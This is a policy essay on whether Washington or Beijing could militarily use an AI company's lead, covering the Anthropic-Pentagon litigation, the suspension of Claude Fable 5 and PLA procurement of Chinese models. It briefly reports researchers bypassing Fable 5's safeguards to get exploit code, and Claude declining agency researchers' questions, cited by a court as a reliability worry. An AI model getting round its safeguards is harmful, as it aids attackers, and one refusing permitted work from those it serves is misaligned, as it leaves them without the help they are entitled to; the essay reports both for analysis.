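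Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He argued that AI could assemble scattered records, many of which the government can buy without a warrant, into a picture of any American's life, and that the law had not caught up. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary, but that current models were too unreliable to select and engage targets without a person. He offered to work with the Pentagon on their reliability, but said it had not accepted. He added that, to his knowledge, the two restrictions had not slowed the armed forces' use of Claude.

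By his account, the Pentagon threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to call Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act to force the removal of the safeguards. He found the last two threats contradictory because they treated Claude as both dangerous and essential.

The Pentagon's case rests on who should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool and what happens if a tool fails in battle. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later argued on CNBC that the department's suppliers include weapons makers, and that it couldn't rely on software those suppliers may not use for weapons development or battlefield management. He described broader restrictions than Amodei's two exceptions, and the uses Amodei listed included operational planning.

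On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label on social media. The Pentagon also announced a deal with OpenAI that day. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. In Amodei (2026), *Where things stand with the Department of War*, the company offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost during the transition because the country was in major combat operations. Hegseth had carried out two of the three threats but did not invoke the Defense Production Act.

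He had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that the law covers | An adversary may compromise a national security system | Any person may sabotage or manipulate a product the government uses |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
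| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the label for the time being | 8 April: left the label in place |
| Main ruling | 27 August: label unlawful | 25 September: label lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position on 20 November | Permanent injunction against the label | Exclusion in force, request for a rehearing pending |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public views. The D.C. Circuit thought that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic had accepted that the Pentagon may choose its contractors. It objected that a law aimed at hostile saboteurs was being used against an American company because of its public statements and its position in contract talks.

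The D.C. Circuit majority held that the law does not require a hostile motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority was persuaded by evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had told the government a possible operation would breach its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model stopped cooperating during an operation, and the court found this reasonable. It also resolved doubts about the statute's meaning in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Judges who read the Defense Production Act in the same way would give a president considerable discretion.

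According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory push updates. The majority also counted the refusals against Anthropic, although the company had since resolved them. In dissent, Judge Henderson argued that the law does require malicious intent. On the majority's reading, a supplier's influence over a model starts with training, so the Pentagon could not remove that influence merely by running its own copy.

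Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. A week later 17 former national security officials supported the request, warning that companies would stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a ban (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, Michael repeated that the company was a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon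 was not using Claude for "war activities".

### How much a refusal matters

The government won the right to exclude Anthropic, which is a different power from the one Mueller had in mind. Each measure it took moved Claude further from the armed forces. The label did hurt the company by keeping defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic puts its losses in the billions of dollars, far above the value of the award. Other companies will have noticed, and the threat of a similar ban may do more than any statute to win their consent.

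Washington may find it easier to use a lead shared by several companies than a lead held by one. The Pentagon was able to exclude Anthropic because it had other suppliers. Suppose that four American companies have models good enough for a military task, and that each has an independent 50% chance of agreeing in time. The chance that at least one agrees is then 94%, compared with 50% if only one company has the capability. If each of the other four steps of conversion has a 90% chance of success, the total chance is about 62% with four companies and 33% with one. Only the four-company total exceeds the 50% threshold in the calculation of whether a lagging government should attack now or wait, with no later chance to attack.

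The assumption of independence is generous, because employees of these companies share many opinions and sometimes act together. Thousands of Google employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let its contract lapse. In 2026, some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic's request to suspend the label. But Project Maven continued with other contractors, and by 2025 Google was again taking Pentagon money for AI. Staff can delay a company or change its terms, but nothing so far suggests that they can keep a capability from the government if another company offers it.

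Foreign money looks like a weaker restraint. SoftBank of Japan is one of OpenAI's largest investors, and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC has a stake in Anthropic. These investors can complain and perhaps sell their shares, but they can't exempt an American company from a US government order. Foreign customers matter more to the companies' income. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, agreed to provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries. A company with many such customers has good reason to resist becoming an arm of one government. But in June 2026, Washington cut off all foreign users' access to Anthropic's best models in a single evening.

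### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, for finding and fixing weaknesses in software. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order under export control law to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model in the United States or abroad.

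The government caused the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, although it did not order a complete shutdown. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the government's action the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

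The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal account that also traced the Commerce Department's alarm to Amazon. Britain's AI Security Institute had separately reported progress in breaking the safeguards, but it was unclear whether this played any part.

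Anthropic thought the order was an overreaction. It said that older and weaker models, including some from its competitors, found the same vulnerabilities in its tests, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The company had a great deal to lose in the dispute, and the government has not published its evidence. Anthropic did train a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

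On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations, which numbered more than 100 and included federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In the meantime officials had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

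By then Anthropic had promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, assign staff to help officials test them, and supply computing power for the work. These promises concern the first two steps of conversion, knowledge and access. An export order had produced more cooperation on those steps in 18 days than months of argument over military contract terms had. But early access for testing does not permit the government to use a model in war, and the order gave it no way to make Anthropic adapt the model for military work.

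Officials also seem to have stayed interested in Anthropic's hacking capability while excluding its other products. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. The former officials who supported Anthropic cited the Pentagon's continuing interest in Mythos as an example of what could be lost under the ban. Their point is strongest for a capability that no other supplier can match.

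### Judging what a company has

The central technical question in the Fable 5 affair was whether Amazon's finding revealed a new danger or something that many models could already do, and few officials could answer it for themselves. RAND had simulated a larger version of this problem a year earlier. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised an imaginary president. They first learned that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company asked for direct government support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI.

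In both halves of the exercise, participants had to judge technical claims that they could not check. The company stood to gain from being believed, and the Chinese timetable assumed a rate of progress that nobody had demonstrated. Participants wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly, to know whether being first would bring a lasting advantage, and to have a settled way of working with the companies before a crisis. Some suggested giving the companies sensitive or even classified government data to speed them up.

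The players' views on timing depended on what they thought AGI was. Those who expected whoever reached it first to gain a large advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. An exercise like this can show which questions officials would ask, but not how a real president would act. Still, it suggests that a company's announcement could prompt a government to act before anyone had verified the claim. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, which gives Washington a better basis for judgment than the players had. According to Anthropic, its researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the new filter and found both versions extraordinarily strong.

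### Weeks, months or years

Washington can stop a model within hours, but using one takes longer, and the time depends on the task. The quickest case is a hacking model for specialists who already have secure computers and clearance. A few weeks seems possible if the company consents and officials have tested the model before release. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy set a target of fielding new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, but the target doesn't show that the military has done this. Even once a model runs on a military network, it may take months more to work reliably against a defended target.

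Replacing a model takes months. The Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, even though it had announced a deal with OpenAI within hours of the break. Analysts had built their work around Claude, and a substitute has to be tested and its users retrained. The order to remove Claude also came during a war, when delay was harmful.

Compelling an unwilling company would probably take months too, more because of the work involved than because of the courts. General Motors, a willing company copying an existing design, needed about five months to deliver 30,000 ventilators under its 2020 contract. In court, Anthropic won its first ruling 23 days after the formal label, but the D.C. Circuit let the other label stand while it considered the case, and didn't decide until more than six months after Hegseth's determination. A president who invoked the Defense Production Act might therefore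 get a long period of compliance before losing, if he lost at all.

An advantage across the armed forces would take years to build, as Mueller expects, and nothing in the 2026 record contradicts him. Overturning the military balance with China would require new aircraft, factories and doctrine, none of which were needed to plan operations with Claude. It would also require a company that kept improving the model for as long as the work lasted. If American companies were six months ahead, Washington might have time to give its hackers a better tool, but not to rebuild its forces.

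## Could Beijing use a lead held by Chinese companies?

Beijing could probably get hold of an AI model built by a Chinese company, but it is much less clear that it could make the model useful to its armed forces. American officials often assume that Beijing would have none of the trouble with its AI companies that Washington had with Anthropic, which would make a lead held by a Chinese company as good as one held by the state. In a statement published by the House Select Committee on China, for example, a member of Congress argued that any Chinese company, wherever it operates, is "subject to the CCP's [Chinese Communist Party's] national security laws".

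A Chinese lead is hypothetical for now. Mahmood (2026), who testified before the same committee, cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

### What the law requires

People who claim that Beijing could use a lead held by Chinese companies usually have the National Intelligence Law of 2017 in mind. Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they learn about it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request this help without a judge's permission. A company that objects can complain to a higher authority, but it has no obvious way to get a court to block the request before it has to comply.

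Article 7 is broad, but it concerns intelligence work. An agency could plausibly use it to get a copy of a model's weights for spying, but it is a weaker basis for ordering engineers to retrain a model for the army. The penalty for obstruction is also lighter than under the American Defense Production Act, at up to 15 days' detention unless the conduct amounts to a crime. In a war, Beijing could turn to its 2010 law on defence mobilization, which lets governments requisition civilian resources once the state has ordered a mobilization. It defines these as facilities, equipment, sites and other materials, which clearly covers data centres but less clearly weights.

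On paper, then, the two countries' powers are more alike than the common claim suggests. The countries differ in what happens to a company that refuses. Anthropic could sue its government and still sell shares to the public while the dispute went on. Chinese courts answer to the Party, and a Chinese company needs regulators' goodwill to launch products, list its shares and buy foreign chips. In November 2020 regulators halted the share offering of the payments company Ant Group less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized them in a speech. An executive who remembers that is unlikely to refuse a government request because of how Article 7 is worded.

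### Party committees and special shares

The Party also has organizations inside companies. Its constitution calls for one in any workplace with at least three full members, and company law requires firms to let them operate. In a state-owned enterprise, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board makes them. In a private company, it has the narrower formal role of promoting Party policy and seeing that the firm obeys the law. Such a committee gives officials a way to learn what a laboratory is working on and tell it what they want, but its existence doesn't prove that it directs research.

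The state also holds small stakes with special rights, often called golden shares. Typically a state fund buys 1% of a subsidiary and gains a board seat and a veto over some decisions. A state-backed company bought such a stake in ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary in 2021, and a fund linked to the internet regulator took a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. Officials designed these shares mainly to control news and video. A director who can veto an article on a news app has no evident power over the training of a model, though the board seat could help the state seek more control.

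DeepSeek shows how hard it is to interpret a Chinese company's ties to the state. China Brief's *Strategic Snapshot* (2025), a digest of articles from the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, lists several. DeepSeek's Beijing arm was among 30 main drafters of a national plan for data security standards, its affiliate High-Flyer held the official status of "high-tech enterprise", and senior officials in its home province of Zhejiang coordinate whole supply chains with the heads of industry associations. These connections are real, but hundreds of thousands of Chinese firms hold the high-tech status, which brings a lower tax rate, and American companies also help draft standards.

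### What Beijing has done with its power

In 2026 Beijing used its power over AI companies mostly to stop people and technology from leaving the country. In The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, Bloomberg's sources said that founders, researchers and executives at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need approval to travel abroad. State enterprises have long held their executives' passports, but extending the practice to private firms is unusual, and officials choose people by their importance to the country and not just by rank. In September, InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) relayed another Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives need approval too. That month, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026),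 the government announced exit bans for people it thinks endanger industrial or technological security.

Beijing has applied the same approach to companies and models. It made Meta unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI firm that had moved from China to Singapore, and reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China during the investigation. In October it proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), foreigners could still use Chinese models online, but transferring the technology or running it on servers abroad would face closer oversight.

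These measures show that Beijing can keep people and technology at home, but not that it can make a laboratory produce what the army needs. They may also weaken the laboratory, since engineers with global ambitions may now leave earlier in their careers, as the Straits Times notes. The state's oversight of companies also has gaps. InternetUA mentions a report that the internet regulator was examining whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed their users' queries to Claude, so officials apparently had to investigate how two leading Chinese developers were running their services.

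There is no public record of a Chinese frontier developer refusing a military request, or of the state forcing one to hand over a model. This is weak evidence that such disputes haven't happened, because neither the company nor the state would have any reason to publicize them.

### Who sells AI to the Chinese military

Chinese leaders have tried for decades to get more military benefit from the civilian economy. In 1978, Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. The present policy, military-civil fusion, dates from 2007 and became central under Xi Jinping. It aims to move technology from civilian firms to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and to open defence contracts to more competitors. In recent years officials have used the term less in public, though their goals seem unchanged.

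The best public evidence on how this works for AI comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. It identifies 1,560 organizations that won at least one contract and analyzes the 338 that won two or more. Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership, which it classifies as nontraditional vendors. They make up 72% of the 338, the source of the often quoted "nearly three-quarters".

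These nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned enterprises or research institutions. But among contracts with a published price, state-owned enterprises won $242.9 million worth, against $100.8 million for the nontraditional vendors, and their average contract was worth more than four times as much. China Electronics Technology Group, a state defence conglomerate, won the most contracts, with 90. Only one nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, reached 20.

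McFaul and colleagues relied on companies' own descriptions of their ownership, and they warn that many of these vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. So the 72% figure doesn't measure how many suppliers are private in the American sense. The notices also exclude classified purchases and cover a wide range of goods, including drones, translation software and virtual reality training.

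The study contains very little about frontier developers. Most of the vendors are small specialists, and two-thirds were founded after 2010. Sichuan Tengden, for instance, makes a combat drone that the PLA Rocket Force has flown around Japan and Taiwan. Only five of the 338 organizations are headquartered in Zhejiang, where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based. The data end in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek's R1 model made the company famous. The study does establish that private firms bid for this work willingly. A public contract can lead to better-paid secret ones, and registered suppliers receive subsidies. With this many willing sellers, Beijing would seldom need to invoke Article 7.

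### Military orders that name DeepSeek and Qwen

Newer procurement records do mention the leading developers. In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published a joint investigation, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released with an annex on the developer Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the records that the investigators found:

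- In October 2024 the military wanted Zhipu's GLM models for an office network, where it could adapt them.
- In January 2026 it sought servers for a command information system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.
- In May it asked for comments on a project to develop software and AI agents with DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax models, all on a network without internet access.
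- In July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a training site for hackers, to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

These are all purchasing documents, and the committees did not identify any operation that relied on DeepSeek. The notices also don't show that DeepSeek or Alibaba took part. Both companies publish the weights of many of their models, so a contractor can download and install them on a military network without telling the developer. Chinese military researchers have done the same with an American model, adapting Meta's Llama for intelligence work, and nobody concluded that Meta was working for the PLA. According to NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found military-linked researchers training small local systems on the outputs of American models. One military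 unit in Beijing had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries.

The evidence about Zhipu is more direct. The committees reported that people associated with the Cyberspace Force's 1st Bureau, which they understand to handle signals intelligence and cyber espionage, had visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. Both committee chairmen want tighter restrictions on Chinese models, so they have an interest in the more alarming reading. Still, the repeated visits are hard to explain as a way to get Zhipu's models, which are free to download.

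Open publication gives the PLA and the Pentagon the same instant access, so a Chinese company that published its best model would not give Beijing an advantage to use. A Chinese lead would matter to an American planner only if the company kept its best model private, by choice or on the state's orders. Beijing could come to use its new oversight of releases abroad to keep models private, although in October DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas.

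### The obstacles that Chinese experts see

Chinese military writers are less confident about using AI than is commonly claimed. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), another CSET study, examined 130 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Officers or researchers at military institutions wrote 20 of them, and engineers in the defence industry wrote 16. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead in military AI.

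Many of their complaints are about data. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the navy keeps some records on paper and seldom digitizes them. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data to train systems on, and exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. Others worried that jamming would cut drones' communication links, that Chinese sensors lagged behind the best foreign ones, and that units were developing unmanned equipment without common standards. They also doubted that anyone could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. Several distrusted AI itself, because commanders can't see why it recommends what it does.

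A better model from a private company would not solve most of these problems. It could help write code or sort reports, but it can't supply combat records that don't exist or make incompatible radios work together. Some authors did want commercial firms to help process military data, which is what military-civil fusion is for.

Bresnick cautions that the authors may not know about secret programmes, that censorship may have removed some criticism, and that the American military has many of the same difficulties. The last of the articles appeared a month after the release of ChatGPT, so they don't discuss models that can write software or plan an attack on a network. They are better evidence about slow, equipment-heavy uses of AI than about hacking.

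### Does Beijing want AGI?

How quickly the state would move to take over a company's breakthrough depends partly on what its leaders want from AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the House Select Committee on China in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a tool across the country and do not aim to achieve AGI (Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). If he is right, Beijing would treat a better model from Alibaba mainly as something for factories, hospitals and government offices to use.

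In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, a Jamestown Foundation brief, Johnson (2025) argues that Beijing wants AGI as a sovereign capability, controlled by the state and not dependent on foreigners. He traces this goal through official documents, starting with the 2017 national AI plan, which made general intelligence a research target. In 2020, the Beijing city government and two ministries backed a new institute for AGI. In 2023, the city promised to pool computing power and explore new paths to AGI, and in April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI. Most commentators read the national "AI+" plan of August 2025 as a programme for spreading applications, but Johnson sees it as part of the same effort because widespread use pays for frontier research.

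Johnson shows convincingly that officials fund work under the name of AGI, but he is less convincing about how much AGI matters to the leadership. The Chinese term he translates as AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would cover any large language model, and some of his examples are contests for industrial applications. He acknowledges that Xi's important 2018 speech did not use the term. On the day that Chan testified, the House Select Committee on China took a view close to Johnson's, concluding in *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) that Beijing wants control of everything from chips to applications, partly to strengthen its military. But a government could want its own chips and models without believing in AGI.

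The two readings disagree more about what Beijing does in ordinary times than about what it would do in a crisis. If Chan is right, Beijing has no plan for a Chinese laboratory pulling ahead and would be late to start using the lead. But Xi held his Politburo session only about three months after R1's release, so the leadership can change its priorities quickly when a company surprises it.

### The two countries compared

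Beijing's advantages are concentrated in the first two steps of conversion.

| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Learn what the company has | Voluntary testing, and early access that companies have promised | Companies must register public AI services; Party members work inside firms; unreleased models are harder to see |
| Gain access | By contract; a company can refuse and sue | Refusal is very risky; published weights need no permission |
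| Adapt the model | More advanced chips; contractors already serve classified networks | Fewer advanced chips; poor military data |
| Field it | Reported use of Claude in two operations in 2026 | Orders for servers and a cyber range; no live operation identified |
| Decide to use it | The president, under some pressure from Congress and the public | The Party leadership, with a military that lacks recent experience of war |

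Chips are probably the largest difference. A US congressional commission found that the gap in computing power remains significant, mainly because of American export controls, and that the PLA is itself seeking Nvidia's best chips, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*. State command sometimes makes the shortage worse. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* reports President Trump's claim that Beijing has broadly refused to let its companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips because it wants China to develop its own. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a model after officials encouraged it to train on Huawei's chips, and then went back to Nvidia's. But a state that can command companies could also take chips from several of them for one military project.

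An American planner who accepts the common claim might give Beijing a 95% chance of success at each of the first two steps and 90% at each of the other three. The chance of completing all five is then about 66%. If the planner lowers adapting and fielding to 70% each, to allow for chips, data and the problems that Bresnick's authors describe, the chance falls to about 40%. These numbers are invented, but the two results are on opposite sides of 50%, the threshold at which a government with no later chance to attack would attack now, given the costs used earlier.

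The right estimate depends on the capability the planner fears. A few hundred military hackers need little computing power to run a model that a company has already trained, and no combat records or new radios. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS 2026) judges that Chinese systems can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. So 66% may be about right for a hacking tool, but even 40% within a few years looks high for AI that would make the whole PLA fight better.

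A planner who puts the chance of conversion at 66% also needs better intelligence to justify waiting. Using the same invented figures, with a loss of 0.20 for a later attack, waiting is better than attacking now only if the planner has at least a 72% chance of detecting conversion in time, compared with 50% when the chance of conversion is 60%. That is hard to achieve in China, where the army can install a published model without signing anything with its developer, and a company that objected would be unlikely to do so in public.

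## What does a rival government see when it looks at another country's AI companies?

The chance that Washington or Beijing could use a company's lead affects the risk of war only by changing a rival's estimate of that chance. A Chinese planner can read about Anthropic's lawsuits, and an American planner can read the PLA's purchasing notices, but neither can attend the meetings in which officials and executives agree on what a company will do. So each has to make an assumption about whether the foreign company acts for itself or for its government.

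That assumption can decide whether a lagging government attacks. In the calculation used earlier, a lagging government with no later chance to attack would do so if it thought conversion more likely than not. Suppose it puts the chance of conversion at 59% if the company obeys its government and at 33% if the company is free to delay or refuse. It would then attack if it were more than about 65% sure that the company obeys.

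A rival would need to hold other beliefs as well before starting a preventive war. Patell and Guest note that it may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, or that the United States would use one to threaten the rival's survival. A rival that thought each of these three claims 70% likely, given the ones before it, would put the chance that all three are true at about one in three. Private ownership mainly affects the second claim, because a company's breakthrough puts the United States on track only if the government can use it.

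### What Chinese officers saw in AlphaGo

Patell and Guest warn that foreign governments may see ties between a company and its government where none exist. Their example is AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, a laboratory belonging to Google's parent company. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. They quote Xiao (2025), who found in *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* that Chinese military researchers "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities".

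In a doctoral thesis at Columbia University, Xiao used more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to estimate AlphaGo's effect. The thesis uses the synthetic control method, which takes cases that an event should not have affected and weights them so that together they match the affected case before the event. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. By this measure, PLA publications on military AI rose significantly after AlphaGo, and Xiao calls it a "Sputnik moment" for China. From a closer reading of the texts, Xiao concluded that the Chinese military had taken DeepMind's abilities as a signal of American power in AI.

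The method can't separate the effect of AlphaGo from that of other AI events in the same years. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022, dates the surge in interest to 2015 and 2016. In late 2014 the American defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, had announced the "Third Offset", a strategy that many Chinese writers understood as using AI to keep the United States ahead of China and Russia. The White House also published two papers on national AI policy in the year of AlphaGo's victory. So part of the rise that Xiao measured may be a response to the American government.

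These events also make the Chinese reading of AlphaGo more reasonable than it first looks. The Pentagon had just said that it wanted such technology, and an American-owned company had shown how good it was. The most cited and most downloaded of the 140 articles, co-written by Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University, analysed how AlphaGo worked and what it might do for military command. Kania (2017), in *AlphaGo and Beyond*, reported that the match also led to high-level PLA seminars, and noted that the PLA was learning from a game when it usually learns from other countries' wars.

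But a rival can use a company to judge how advanced a country is without believing that the country's government can command the company. Kania called AlphaGo a demonstration of the sophistication of American AI, but she wasn't suggesting that the Pentagon controlled DeepMind. The passage that Patell and Guest quote goes further, since a state can use an "extension of state capabilities". Xiao's publication counts show that a company's achievement alarmed a foreign military, but they can't show which of the two beliefs the officers held. The claim about control rests on Xiao's reading of the texts.

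The officers who treated AlphaGo as American state power also had some details wrong. DeepMind's team worked in London, and when Google bought the laboratory in 2014, its founders reportedly obtained a promise that nobody would use its technology for military purposes. A Hoover Institution essay describes the Chinese government's worry more loosely, as concern about the superiority of "Western" AI. But a Chinese analyst who ignored the promise would eventually have been proved right, because in February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons. A company's policy on military work is weak evidence of what it will do ten years later, and a state that fears a power shift has to think that far ahead.

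Hu's writing at the time follows the logic of a window of vulnerability. He thought China could gradually catch up in mechanized equipment and military networks, but not necessarily in AI: "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up". A government that believed this about a rival's lead would have a reason to act early. China responded with research and, in July 2017, a national AI plan, and most of the 140 articles call for catching up with the United States. But a program that plays Go posed no immediate danger, so this restraint is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a model that could break into its command systems.

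### How American officials judged Chinese companies

Washington has had to make the same judgment about Chinese companies for much longer. Kot uses American export controls to trace how it did so, drawing on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer leave another less safe. The dilemma is worse when outsiders can't tell whether a technology is for civilian or military use. Kot blames this confusion on companies' subordination to the state and on close ties between civilian and military industries.

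For two decades after the Korean War began, American officials assumed that anything China gained from trade would help its army, so they kept an almost complete embargo until 1971. In the 1980s they knowingly sold China some military equipment because they wanted it to be a stronger counterweight to the Soviet Union. After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Washington banned arms sales but still wanted to sell computers, so it treated civilian and military buyers differently. Under rules adopted in 1996, without a licence, an American firm could sell a Chinese civilian buyer a computer more than three times as fast as one it could sell to a military buyer.

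This policy required officials to know who the buyer was. Kot thinks they were too confident that they knew, partly because many people in the West expected trade to make China more liberal. Chinese defence conglomerates had reorganized as commercial corporations and were buying technology abroad. As late as 2020, about $22.6 billion of American exports to China involved dual-use technology, and nearly 98% of it was exported without a licence.

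The telecommunications company Huawei did much to end this confidence. In 2012 a House committee concluded that Huawei had failed to explain clearly its relations with the Chinese government and military, and officials in several countries cited the committee's report for years. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to the buyers it names. Just before Huawei was added, Kot counted 132 Chinese entities on the list that were accused of supporting the military. By March 2025 there were 712. In October 2022, Washington restricted exports of advanced chips to all of China instead of judging one buyer at a time.

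Two lawsuits show how thin the public evidence could be. Xiaomi, which makes smartphones, and Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, both sued the Pentagon for calling them Chinese military companies. A judge temporarily blocked Xiaomi's listing, and the Pentagon then removed the company. It also removed Hesai, but soon relisted it on new grounds and won in court in 2025. Some analysts suspected that the Pentagon had backed down to avoid revealing secret intelligence. Outsiders couldn't tell whether officials were withholding evidence or had very little.

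By the time members of Congress questioned the head of TikTok in 2023, the burden of proof had shifted to the companies, and no answer he gave seemed to reduce their suspicion. *Red Lines* (2026), a Center for a New American Security report on China's most advanced AI, describes a Communist Party that "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". An American who starts from that description will assume that DeepSeek's next model belongs to the state, although Kot notes that public evidence tying DeepSeek to the PLA was limited in early 2025.

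Kot acknowledges that hostility could cause both the export controls and the belief that Chinese firms are arms of the state. The 1980s support this possibility, since Washington didn't worry about the difference between civilian and military buyers while it regarded China as a partner. In another paper, Xiao uses a game-theoretic model to argue that states often impose sanctions when their leverage is about to erode, and that Washington imposed the 2022 chip controls as China neared technological independence. Kot's account may explain why the controls became so broad, and Xiao's why they came when they did. If Xiao is right, a government that expects to lose its leverage can use economic measures long before it considers force.

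Kot did not study how China sees American companies, and calls this a weakness. He suggests two reasons Beijing might doubt that they are independent of their government. Marxist theory treats the state as the manager of business interests, so any claim that the two are clearly separate would look like a pretence. Chinese planners also studied the American defence industry closely when they designed military-civil fusion, which suggests that they see American companies and the Pentagon as already well integrated.

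### Would Anthropic's refusal persuade anyone?

A company that says it is independent gives a rival little information, because a company that took orders would say the same. A public fight with the government is better evidence, since an obedient company would seldom have one. Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks an American company has a 10% chance of getting into a dispute like Anthropic's if it obeys its government and a 50% chance if it is independent. An analyst who had been 80% sure that American companies obey would now be only 44% sure. One who had been 95% sure would still be 79% sure, which is above the 65% at which the lagging government in the example attacks. The dispute would therefore persuade moderates but not the most suspicious officials.

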